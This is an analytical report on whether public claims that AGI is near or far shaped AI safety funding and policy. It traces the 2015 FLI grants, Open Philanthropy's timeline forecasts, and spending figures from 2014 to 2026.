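# How public claims that AGI is near or far have shifted AI safety funding and policy

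## What counts as a claim that AGI is near or far, and how can its effect be traced?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Since about 2015, company heads, scientists, investors and critics have told the public either that AGI is close or that it is too distant to matter. These claims could affect how much charitable funders spend on research into the dangers of AI, how fast companies build it, and whether governments intervene. It is hard to establish whether they do, because speakers often mean different things by AGI, and because progress in AI influences both the speakers and their listeners at the same time.

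### Terms

Many people who say AGI is near or far never define it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, define it as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks, and admit that they have nothing more precise in mind. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on a financial test, under which AGI arrives when it generates at least $100 billion in profits. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, cites that test as a sign of how far the idea has drifted from technical milestones. A system could pass one of these tests years before the other, so whether AGI is near depends partly on how the speaker defines it.

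Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly everything. Some funders and survey designers prefer to ask about transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term is defined by AI's effects, so a system could qualify without matching people at everything. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive, and a short timeline is an estimate that it will arrive soon.

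Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. AI safety is the wider field, which also includes testing, security and policy work aimed at preventing severe harm. A grant to a think tank that drafts AI legislation therefore counts as spending on AI safety but not on alignment. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models.

### Forecasts, announcements, warnings and dismissals

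A near claim is a public statement that AGI has arrived or will arrive within about ten years. A far claim is a public statement that AGI is decades off, impossible, or too distant to affect present decisions. A forecast for a specific year can become a near claim as time passes, even if the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, estimated a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by 2028. That date was seventeen years away, so the forecast fit neither label well, but by 2018 it was only ten years away and the same forecast had become a near claim.

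Other speakers announce that AGI is already here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig did so in 2023, citing large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and others did so in 2026. Whether they are right depends almost entirely on how AGI is defined. Dismissals are just as hard to test. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that "we're not that close" to AGI despite the media hype. He gave no number of years, so no particular date would prove him wrong.

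A risk warning is a public statement that advanced AI could cause catastrophe. The best known came from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, in late May 2023. It was a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and it gave no date. A person could sign it while expecting AGI in five years or in fifty, since a danger fifty years off may still need decades of preparation. Fisher and Severini point out that even experts who agree that AGI is coming often disagree openly about when. A near claim also doesn't have to be a warning. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, said in 2025 that AGI would begin to happen in 2030, and talked about curing diseases and finding new sources of energy. Listeners may still infer a near date from a warning that gives none, and the warning can then affect them much as a near claim would.

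People who study the same AI systems reach opposite conclusions about timing. Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge explains little of this, because the two camps hold different views of how technology changes over time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that any single technology grows fast and then levels off along an S-shaped curve, but he holds that each new technology starts a steeper curve than the last, so total growth stays exponential until human and machine intelligence fuse in the mid-2040s. The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. Modis's method has also produced wrong forecasts. In 2005 he projected that internet use would level off at around 72%, but twenty years later it stood at about 92% in the United States. Economists describe the dispute in terms of bottlenecks.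 Growth speeds up if new ideas outpace the obstacles to progress and slows down if they don't. Fisher and Severini cite one estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which supports the case for a slowdown.

Their argument suits forecasts for the 2040s better than forecasts for the next two years, which events will settle regardless of anyone's view of history, but it does help with tracing effects. Claims that AGI is near depend on temperament as well as on the state of the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who quit Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI, has attributed his concern partly to being "mildly depressed". Claims can therefore vary while the technology stays the same, and researchers can use that variation to help separate the influence of the claims from that of the technology. They couldn't do so if claims simply followed the technology.

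### The problem of cause

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Beyond the AI Hype*, by the Centre for Future Generations, reports that news coverage of AI then rose sharply. Private funding for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion in 2023. Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world rose from 1,247 to 2,175. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The extinction statement followed in May. Money and political attention rose after these warnings, but the rise also followed ChatGPT's release, and the warnings may have been part of the response to it. Yearly totals therefore cannot show how much of the rise the warnings caused.

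Even the order of events is easy to get wrong. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate after ChatGPT, describes the European Commission as moving swiftly to legislate in response to arguments about AI risk, but the Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. The study also draws on earlier research in which politicians and the news media shape each other's agendas, so heavy coverage of a warning may result from political interest as well as cause it.

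People who make these claims also have interests at stake. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that some company heads warn of catastrophe because regulation would protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals. His own firm invests in technology companies and stands to gain from lighter rules. Researchers who study the dangers of AI need grants. These interests don't make a claim false, but they make its timing harder to interpret. A company can claim that AGI is near the week before it announces a funding round it has already negotiated, in which case the claim didn't cause the funding that followed.

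The stronger evidence that a claim mattered is a documented effect, a change that the decision-maker or a record from the time attributes to the claim. The weaker evidence is a timed effect, a change that closely followed a claim, with no record that the claim caused it. In June 2023, less than two weeks after the extinction statement, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a set of initiatives on the global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini recount that he presented them as a direct response to the statement, so this is a documented effect. It is an effect of a risk warning, however, because the statement did not say that AGI was near. The rise in legislative mentions during 2023 is at most a timed effect of the warnings.

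Written records can also be misleading or incomplete. An official may credit a famous letter for a plan that already existed, and a donor who changes course after reading an essay may never write down why. Guterres's speech is good evidence that the statement shaped how he presented his proposals, but weaker evidence that he would have made none without it.

Timed effects can be much more misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose members of a national parliament ask 20 questions a month about AI. On 2 March a company launches an impressive chatbot. On 20 March two hundred scientists publish a letter saying that AGI will arrive within five years. Over the next six months the members ask 50 questions a month. Someone comparing the periods before and after the letter would credit it with 30 extra questions a month, a rise of 150%.

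Suppose a neighbouring country also started at 20 questions a month. The chatbot launched there on the same day, but the newspapers ignored the letter, and the monthly figure rose to 44. The launch alone seems to account for 24 extra questions, which leaves 6 for the letter, a fifth of the first estimate. Even this lower estimate assumes that both parliaments would have reacted alike to the chatbot. Real cases seldom allow such a comparison, because open letters spread across borders about as easily as chatbots do.

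### How expectations act on decisions

Comparisons of this kind can suggest that a claim had an effect without explaining how. One explanation comes from the sociology of expectations, which studies how promises about technology affect the present, whether or not they come true. Brown and Michael's *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) describes this as studying expectations of the future instead of trying to predict it. The paper draws on Harro van Lente, who treats a technological promise as an unspoken contract that attracts attention, steers people's efforts and gives them licence to act.

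*Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes how a promise can lead to funded research. Someone makes a promise, usually a vague one, about a possible world. The promise leads to requirements, which are particular functions the technology should perform. The requirements then define a protected space, with funding and a research project, where people work on meeting them. After several rounds, the gap between the promise and the technology may shrink. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown, Van Lente and colleagues, 2006) is an editorial that later writers have applied to AGI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) takes from it the point that promising a technology brings in investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

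Warnings fit this account as well as promises do, since a credible warning can open a protected space for safety research. The account also covers expectations that fail. Borup and Konrad describe cycles of hype and disappointment, in which expectations grow, collapse and lose their power to coordinate people, and sometimes return later in a different form. Brown and Michael, who studied the transplanting of animal organs into people, add that failed expectations have severely damaged the credibility of whole professions and industries. If an AGI forecast fails, people may be less willing to believe later forecasters.

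In a 1972 article on environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in how the public responds to a problem. In the first stage, the problem exists but few people notice it. In the second, the public discovers it and is alarmed, but also enthusiastic about solving it. In the third, people realise what serious progress would cost. Interest gradually declines in the fourth, and in the last the issue gets little attention, though usually more than before its discovery.

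Downs relied on his impressions, but Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the pattern in data. They coded 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, counting each creation, replacement or abolition of an agency. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade, which came during the height of public concern or just after it. Activity then fell, but not to its earlier level, since existing agencies have staff and clients who defend them. In areas such as defence and welfare, activity averaged 66% more after the peak decade than before it.

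War and the Great Society reforms of the 1960s contributed to several of those peaks, so the peaks are only a rough guide to what an open letter can do. An agency can also change its name without changing its policy. Still, the finding suggests that a study should track more than media attention, because an office that a government creates during an alarm about AI may outlast the alarm.

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why governments act at one moment and not another. His 1984 book separated three streams of activity: problems that compete for attention, policy ideas that specialists develop, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. Change becomes possible when the streams meet in a policy window, but windows are often brief and most close with nothing done. People whom Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs spend time and money tying their preferred solution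 to whatever problem has just caught attention, so it helps to have the solution ready beforehand. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts lobbyists and advocates among the visible policy entrepreneurs, and analysts and academics among the hidden ones.

Kingdon's account complicates the parliamentary example. Perhaps the chatbot opened a policy window and members learned from the scientists' letter how to use it. The letter would then have achieved nothing in a year without a window, and the chatbot alone would have led to questions but no bill. If each needed the other, dividing the credit into 24 and 6 makes little sense. The account's weakness is that anyone who knows a law passed can find a window in hindsight. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, report complaints that scholars apply the framework without defining or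 measuring its main concepts consistently. Kingdon's account is most convincing with evidence from before the decision, such as a dated draft and an official's explanation of why it suddenly got a hearing.

### Promises that nobody can check

Downs expected public interest to fade, and the sociologists expect inflated hopes to collapse. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI avoids the usual disappointment because it attracts "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future. Ordinary hype centres on a product or a breakthrough, and people lose interest when it fails to deliver. Nobody agrees on what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come or how it will make money, so almost nothing that happens this year can show the promise to be false, and investment continues. The main example is the round of up to $40 billion that OpenAI raised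 in April 2025 to pursue AGI, a record for a private technology start-up.

Some forecasts do fit the description. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, which no outcome in 2026 could contradict. But the paper interprets a selection of statements and does not test the idea against funding data. For example, Belsunces Gonçalves says that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles but does not compare the dates of forecasts with the dates of funding rounds. The argument also depends on a far claim of its own, that AGI is not technically feasible. If that is wrong, investors will eventually be able to see whether some of the promises were kept. Belsunces Gonçalves also concedes that research on larger models, followed by ChatGPT's success, gave believers real results to cite.

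A promise with a date and a test would count against deep hype. The $100 billion profit threshold is a crude measure of intelligence, but an accountant could check whether it had been met. No single outcome could prove Legg's 50% chance by 2028 wrong, but anyone could score a large set of such forecasts against what happened. Stronger evidence against deep hype would be investors or governments pulling back after a prominent date passed without AGI, as one would expect with ordinary hype. Steady funding through a series of missed dates would support Belsunces Gonçalves's view, unless the systems had measurably improved in the meantime, which would give investors a reason to stay that didn't depend on the promise being vague.

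## Did the warnings of 2014 and 2015 create funding for AI safety?

In 2014, two small institutes did nearly all the world's work on AI safety, on a combined budget of less than $2 million. Over the following months, a philosopher published a book, famous people issued warnings, and there was a private conference and an open letter. Elon Musk then donated $10 million. By 2016, the field's spending had almost quadrupled. The evidence is unusually good for a case of this kind because the donors gave their reasons in public. It shows that public statements about AI led to some of the new money, but very few of those statements claimed that AGI was near.

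### What the warnings said about dates

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, argued that people might be unable to control a machine much cleverer than themselves once it existed, so they had to solve the problem beforehand. He wrote in the preface that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was close, though he thought one "somewhat likely" this century. He also reported surveys in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. He thought these dates were too early, because they left too little chance of a much later arrival. He was arguing against the view that superintelligence was far enough away to ignore safely for the time being.

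The physicist Stephen Hawking argued along similar lines. In May 2014 he and three other scientists wrote an article titled *Stephen Hawking* for the British newspaper The Independent. They compared AI to aliens sending word that they would arrive in a few decades, and asked whether humanity would just leave the lights on for them. They complained that hardly anyone outside four non-profits was doing serious research on the risks. One of the four was the new Future of Life Institute (FLI), led by the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author of the article. That December, in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", again without giving a date. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, was more optimistic in the same report. He expected full AI within the next few decades but thought people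 would stay in charge of it for a long time.

Musk was the exception in giving a date. In October 2014 he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", and in November he posted a comment on the website Edge about how soon the danger might come. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* quotes him as putting the risk of something seriously dangerous "in the five year timeframe. 10 years at most", and adding that he didn't mean narrow AI. The comment soon disappeared from the site, and SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* reports that he had meant it to be private. So Musk, the largest donor of 2015, may have expected serious danger within a decade, though the public case for his gift didn't depend on that.

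The open letter of January 2015, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), argued that AI was progressing steadily and would affect society more and more, so research on making it "robust and beneficial" was timely. It contained no forecast, so people who disagreed about AGI could all sign it. The signers included Shane Legg, Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, who argued publicly the next year that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Some of them would probably not have signed a letter that put AGI ten years away.

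Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, went further in explaining the letter to the public. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he wrote that human-level AI was at least decades and possibly centuries away, and that people needed all of that time to prepare. Many journalists missed this point. Brundage's 2015 review of Bostrom's book, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, complained about opinion pieces that tried to refute Musk and others by listing what current AI couldn't do. That would be a good reply to a claim that human-level AI was near, but Bostrom had not made that claim.

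### From Puerto Rico to the first grants

FLI held its conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, with funding from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The organisers barred journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. The programme, available in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), included a whole morning on how and when people might create human-level AI. Several of the morning's speakers, including the computer scientist Richard Sutton, let FLI publish files of their talks. Musk spoke that afternoon, in the same session as Bostrom, but the programme has no file of his talk. Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker then attached to the charity evaluator GiveWell, also attended.

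FLI announced the letter on 11 January and Musk's gift on 15 January. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes Musk's reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. FLI's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) gave the same account that July, saying that seeing such wide agreement had moved Musk to fund the programme. The evidence for this effect is strong because Musk himself named the cause within days.

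The letter's effect on Musk is less clear, but it more likely persuaded him that respected researchers would take the money and do the work than that AI was dangerous. He can hardly have needed convincing of the danger, because he had signed the letter himself, was already an adviser to CSER, and had called AI the biggest existential threat three months earlier. Bostrom also thanks him in the book's acknowledgments for discussions held while it was still in draft. Musk also had reason to credit the researchers in public, because their names made the gift look less eccentric.

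The evidence that *Superintelligence* influenced the funding is weaker. *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants*, an early 2015 post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, describes Musk's gift as "motivated in part by" the book, but Musk's quoted statement doesn't mention it. No donor seems to have cited Hawking's warnings as a reason for giving. His warnings came before the money and may have helped make the subject respectable, but their timing is the only evidence that they influenced the funding.

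FLI asked for proposals and heard from nearly 300 applicants. In July it chose 37 teams to share $7.19 million over up to three years. Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000 of this, and the rest came from Musk's $10 million. FLI had capped his share of this round at $6 million and kept the other $4 million for later. Some reports, including the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, mistakenly said the whole $10 million was going to these teams.

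Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why it gave the money. Its staff read the applications and decided that $6 million would leave good ones unfunded. Musk had also required FLI to spend his money at a rate of $2 million a year for three years, which made one-year and two-year projects awkward to fund. Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that FLI could have funded the extra projects without its grant, but fairly likely that some would have found money elsewhere. Its most specific claim about timing was that human-level AI was plausible "sometime this century".

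The top-up is therefore a documented effect of Musk's programme, and only indirectly of the warnings. Open Philanthropy's interest also predated both the programme and the warnings. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists GiveWell's conversations in 2011 with Tallinn and with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit then called the Singularity Institute, which had worked on the problem since 2000. The conference and the letter gave an already interested funder a project to support, the first grants competition aimed at bringing mainstream academics into the subject.

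The largest known award, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for research on AI policy. The other 36 projects received an average of about $160,000 each. The alignment research included three projects on how AI systems could learn what people want by watching them, and one by Benja Fallenstein of MIRI on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests. Other projects were borderline or counted as AI safety only in a broad sense, such as a Stanford study of AI's economic effects and a $136,000 project on keeping AI weapons under human control.

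### How much of the growth came from the grants

The best figures for the field come from Sebastian Farquhar, who compiled them for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a British charity. AI Impacts reprinted his article, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, in 2017. He counted the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe from superintelligence. If an organisation did other things too, he counted only the relevant share. He left out computer scientists who worked on related problems, such as software verification, but had other motives. He tried to date money by when people did the work rather than when a donor announced it, so Musk's $10 million doesn't appear as a spike in January 2015.

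| Spending, $ millions | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | Rise, 2015 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research in universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Technical research in companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| Technical research in non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 0.19 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 0.57 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
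| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 3.28 |

Spending grew by 87% in 2015 and by 100% in 2016. For 2017 Farquhar forecast $10.5 million, a 60% increase, but the categories in his table add up to about $9.1 million, a 39% increase. Most of the difference is a $1 million guess for the Center for Applied Rationality, which he left out of the table.

The FLI grants explain none of the growth in 2015. Most of the projects were due to start around September, and universities take months to release money, so Farquhar assumed that the grantees spent nothing that year. Of the extra $1.53 million, $0.70 million came from non-profits, mainly MIRI, and another $0.70 million came from companies. Some of MIRI's donors may have given more because of the warnings, but Farquhar didn't trace their reasons, so this is at most a timed effect.

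The grants contributed a great deal to the rise in AI safety spending in 2016. Farquhar assumed that grantees spent 37% of their money that year, which comes to about $2.7 million, or 81% of the year's rise of $3.28 million. That share is too high, because $0.90 million of the rise came from companies, which paid for their own research. Everyone else's spending rose by only $2.38 million, which is less than the grantees supposedly spent. Either some of the 37 projects fell outside Farquhar's definition of AI safety, or some grants paid for work that other money would have covered. The grants can therefore explain at most about 73% of the rise. Crediting them only with the new university research, most of which FLI funded, gives a more cautious estimate of a little over a third.

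By the same schedule, grantees would spend 31% of the money, or about $2.2 million, in 2017. That is less than in 2016, so the grants can't explain any of the growth he forecast for 2017. He expected that growth to come from new university centres, outreach and company teams.

All of these figures are rough. Farquhar guessed at company spending by asking around about how researchers spent their time and assuming each one cost $300,000 a year, so the $1.6 million for companies in 2016 represents about five people. He warned that a researcher who left a poorly paid non-profit job for OpenAI would add roughly ten times as much to his spending figures without necessarily getting more done. He also wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his table implies 61%. Farquhar's count attributes part of the growth to FLI's grants, and FLI had an interest in that result because it paid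 for the project that produced the estimates.

### Would the money have come anyway?

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, was improving quickly in these years, and that could have drawn money into safety research without any warnings. Ó hÉigeartaigh attributed the timing of the concern to deep learning and related methods, which had brought sudden progress in recognising images and speech. FLI's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) likewise gives rapid progress as the reason for acting. If that progress prompted the letter and the letter prompted the gift, the progress was partly responsible for the funding.

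But progress alone had not produced much money by then. Neural networks had been winning image-recognition contests since 2012, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, yet Farquhar found no spending on safety research that year in companies or universities. Musk gave ten days after the conference ended, and no change in the technology explains that timing. Open Philanthropy also found research on deep learning under-represented among the winning projects, which doesn't fit well with the theory that deep learning drew in the money directly. It suspected that the small budgets had put off strong applicants, since FLI had told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance.

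The theory fits company spending better. DeepMind and Google had their own reasons to hire safety researchers as their systems improved, and might well have done so without a letter. The warnings may still have played a part, since DeepMind's founders helped organise the conference and Musk helped to found OpenAI in December 2015. Without the warnings, money for safety would probably still have come, but later, and more of it through companies. University research would have been the most likely to go unfunded. Nate Soares of MIRI, who was in Puerto Rico, later called the conference the "turning point" at which leading academics began to take up the subject, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. He was not a neutral witness, but the figures of zero for university research in 2014 and 2015 support his account.

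University research was also the most exposed to a loss of funding. In early 2017 Farquhar warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when the grants to FLI's teams and FHI would end. FLI had just announced a second round, and he thought other donors might fill the gap. The field seems to have avoided the cliff, since Timelines Wiki describes funding in 2018 as steadier. By then Open Philanthropy was making single grants several times the size of FLI's whole first round. Daniel Dewey, who ran its AI programme, had helped FLI run that round.

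## Do funders give more when they expect AGI sooner?

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, topped up FLI's first grants in 2015 and soon became the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. It is the best funder to study because its staff published their forecasts and often their reasons for particular grants. Shorter timelines helped make AI a priority there in 2016 and raise spending in 2026. Between those years, a leading forecast moved by ten years without changing the budget, because the organisation had too few staff to find enough good grants.

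### A 10% chance within 20 years

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, explained why AI was about to become one of its main priorities. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called this view "moderately robust", and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

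Karnofsky started with surveys of experts. In the one he found most useful, leading researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines doing most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He didn't rely much on this, because he thought people had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers who were also his friends: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three others listed the important kinds of reasoning that AI couldn't yet reproduce, and discussed how researchers might solve each one. It wasn't clear that the list was very long, or that anything on it required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's views suggested a chance of at least 10%.

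Public claims seem to have had little influence on this forecast. Karnofsky quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared preventing evil AI to combating overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky set the remark aside because he could find no systematic argument for it and preferred surveys to brief public statements. He was also wary of public alarm, which he thought had already led to inaccurate reporting and could lead to bad regulation.

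Karnofsky also explained how much the forecast mattered. In Open Philanthropy's companion post on the case for funding AI work, he wrote that AI would still be a focus area if the chance within 20 years were negligible, but a lower priority. This documents an effect of a timeline, but not of a public claim that AGI was near. He had also come to believe that researchers could already do useful technical work, whereas he used to think that AI would change too much for early work to matter. In an account published by Open Philanthropy, he described changing his mind about the effective altruism movement and about how far to rely on measurable results, too. In 2016 he mainly committed senior staff time, since he saw few grants that were ready to make.

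### The OpenAI grant

The largest early grant came in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) announced about $2 million for the institute the same month. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), MIRI received $3.75 million over three years, up from a grant of $500,000 the year before.

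Timelines were part of the case for giving OpenAI so much more. Open Philanthropy argued that its AI work would matter most if transformative AI came sooner than expected, within 20 years or less, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than organisations that only worked on reducing risk. But Karnofsky had published the 20-year forecast ten months earlier, so a change in timelines doesn't explain why the grant came when it did. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and the case for the grant depended on the partnership Open Philanthropy proposed in return. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work.

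The forecast and the grant also involved some of the same people. Amodei, who had helped Karnofsky reach the 10% figure, was by then a researcher at OpenAI. He was still a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this on the grant's page. This overlap means the forecast was not an independent check on the grant, though it doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

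### Cotra's forecasts

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced a much more detailed forecast. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains Cotra's method for a general reader. She estimated how much computation a human brain does and assumed that a transformative model would need to be about ten times as big. She then estimated how much trial and error such a model would need to learn the hardest human tasks, which was the most disputed step. From these estimates she calculated the cost of training the model. On demanding assumptions, it was about a million trillion dollars at the time, far more than all the wealth in the world. She then projected when cheaper computing and bigger budgets would make the training affordable.

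Karnofsky summarized the method as giving a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the numbers were still very much in flux. Her own median at the time was about 2050.

Two years later, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) brought that median forward to about 2040 and raised her estimate of the chance by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that AI might only need to automate AI research to transform the world, since it could speed up its own development and then automate the rest of science. She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, and AI had beaten forecasters' predictions on some tests. She acknowledged that social pressure may have played a part, since for two years people had constantly told her that her timelines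 were too long and hardly anyone had told her they were too short.

*Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicted that Cotra's report would affect millions of dollars in funding. Cotra saw little direct effect from revising her forecast. She wrote that an earlier date should in theory move money from areas such as biosecurity to AI, but Open Philanthropy had already wanted to spend more on AI and was limited by its capacity to find and assess grants. She expected the biggest change to be that she would press people harder to work on AI safety. This is good evidence that a shorter timeline need not lead to more giving, because it comes from someone who had good reason to think her forecast mattered.

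Others believe the long timelines of 2020 did real damage. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argued that a median forecast of 30 years to AGI had in effect controlled Open Philanthropy's funding before ChatGPT. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, which had sought that funding, and he recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that decisions about MIRI would rest on views roughly like Cotra's. The philosopher William MacAskill replied that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. Under the same post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter with some inside knowledge agreed that the organisation's median in 2020 was about 30 years. Another thought most of its AI safety money had nonetheless gone to work aimed at shorter timelines, because many staff believed they could make more difference there.

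Both commenters could be right. If AGI is 40 years away, later donors will have time to act, so a funder can reasonably spend most of its money preparing for the chance that AGI arrives in ten years. A funder's median forecast is therefore a poor guide to what it will fund. In 2016, a 10% chance was enough to make AI a priority.

### Ten years of spending

No single count covers 2017 to 2026 using one definition. The table therefore combines the grants already described with an informal January 2025 tally of grant databases, Coefficient's statements and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the funding platform Manifund last updated on 1 November.

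| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient | Wider field | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $35.7M | $10.5M | Three grants, two of them for three years; Farquhar's forecast of the field's spending that year |
| 2018–2022 | about $48M a year | no total | Average of grants from 2017 to 2022 |
| 2023 | $46M | $80M | Grants to reduce risks from advanced AI; the wider figure covers three large funders |
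| 2024 | $63.6M | $111.2M | The same tally, with more funders |
| 2024 | $168M | no total | Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | $351M | no total | The same commitments |
| 2025 | $409M | $566M | Manifund's figures for the main funders |
| 2026 | $1B | $1.85B | What Manifund expects for the year |

These figures can be misleading. In the 2017 row, the largest funder appears to have given more than three times what the whole field spent, because multi-year grants count in full and OpenAI's $30 million is included. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable, so Farquhar's definition would have excluded most of that money.

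The two figures for 2024 differ even more. In the January 2025 tally, Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million of the whole field's $111.2 million, while Coefficient puts its own commitments for 2024 at $168 million. On Coefficient's own count, giving roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025, but comparing the $63.6 million with Manifund's $409 million for 2025 would suggest that it grew more than sixfold.

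The later figures have problems too. Manifund's $409 million figure combines two of Coefficient's funds, one of which also supports work on other catastrophic risks. Yet Coefficient's public database leaves out some large AI grants, including its biggest ever. The field totals for 2025 and 2026 are sums of Manifund's rows, which count some money twice when one funder gives to another. Many of the 2026 figures are targets. Still, growth from roughly $100 million or $200 million in 2024 to well over $1 billion in 2026 is too large for changes in definition to explain.

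### The year of the loudest warnings

Giving doesn't seem to have risen much in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety, slightly less than its average for the previous six years. That average is rough because a few very large grants dominate it. The mean AI safety grant was $1.67 million and the median about $257,000, so one large grant could change a year's total.

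The tally also lists about $30 million in 2023 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, and about $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects. Together with Open Philanthropy, they gave about $80 million in 2023 and about $81 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy's giving rose by 38% in 2024, but the tally shows SFF's falling by more than half. SFF's own totals, which include other causes, rose from $33 million to $41 million that year, so the apparent fall may come from how the tally sorted the grants.

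The warnings may have increased funding after a delay, since grants take months to investigate and new organisations take longer to set up. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a joint fund of just over $10 million for safety research, most of which was paid out in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI announced another $10 million in grants in December 2023. At most, the timing suggests a link to the warnings, because ChatGPT's success had also given the companies new reasons to pay for such work.

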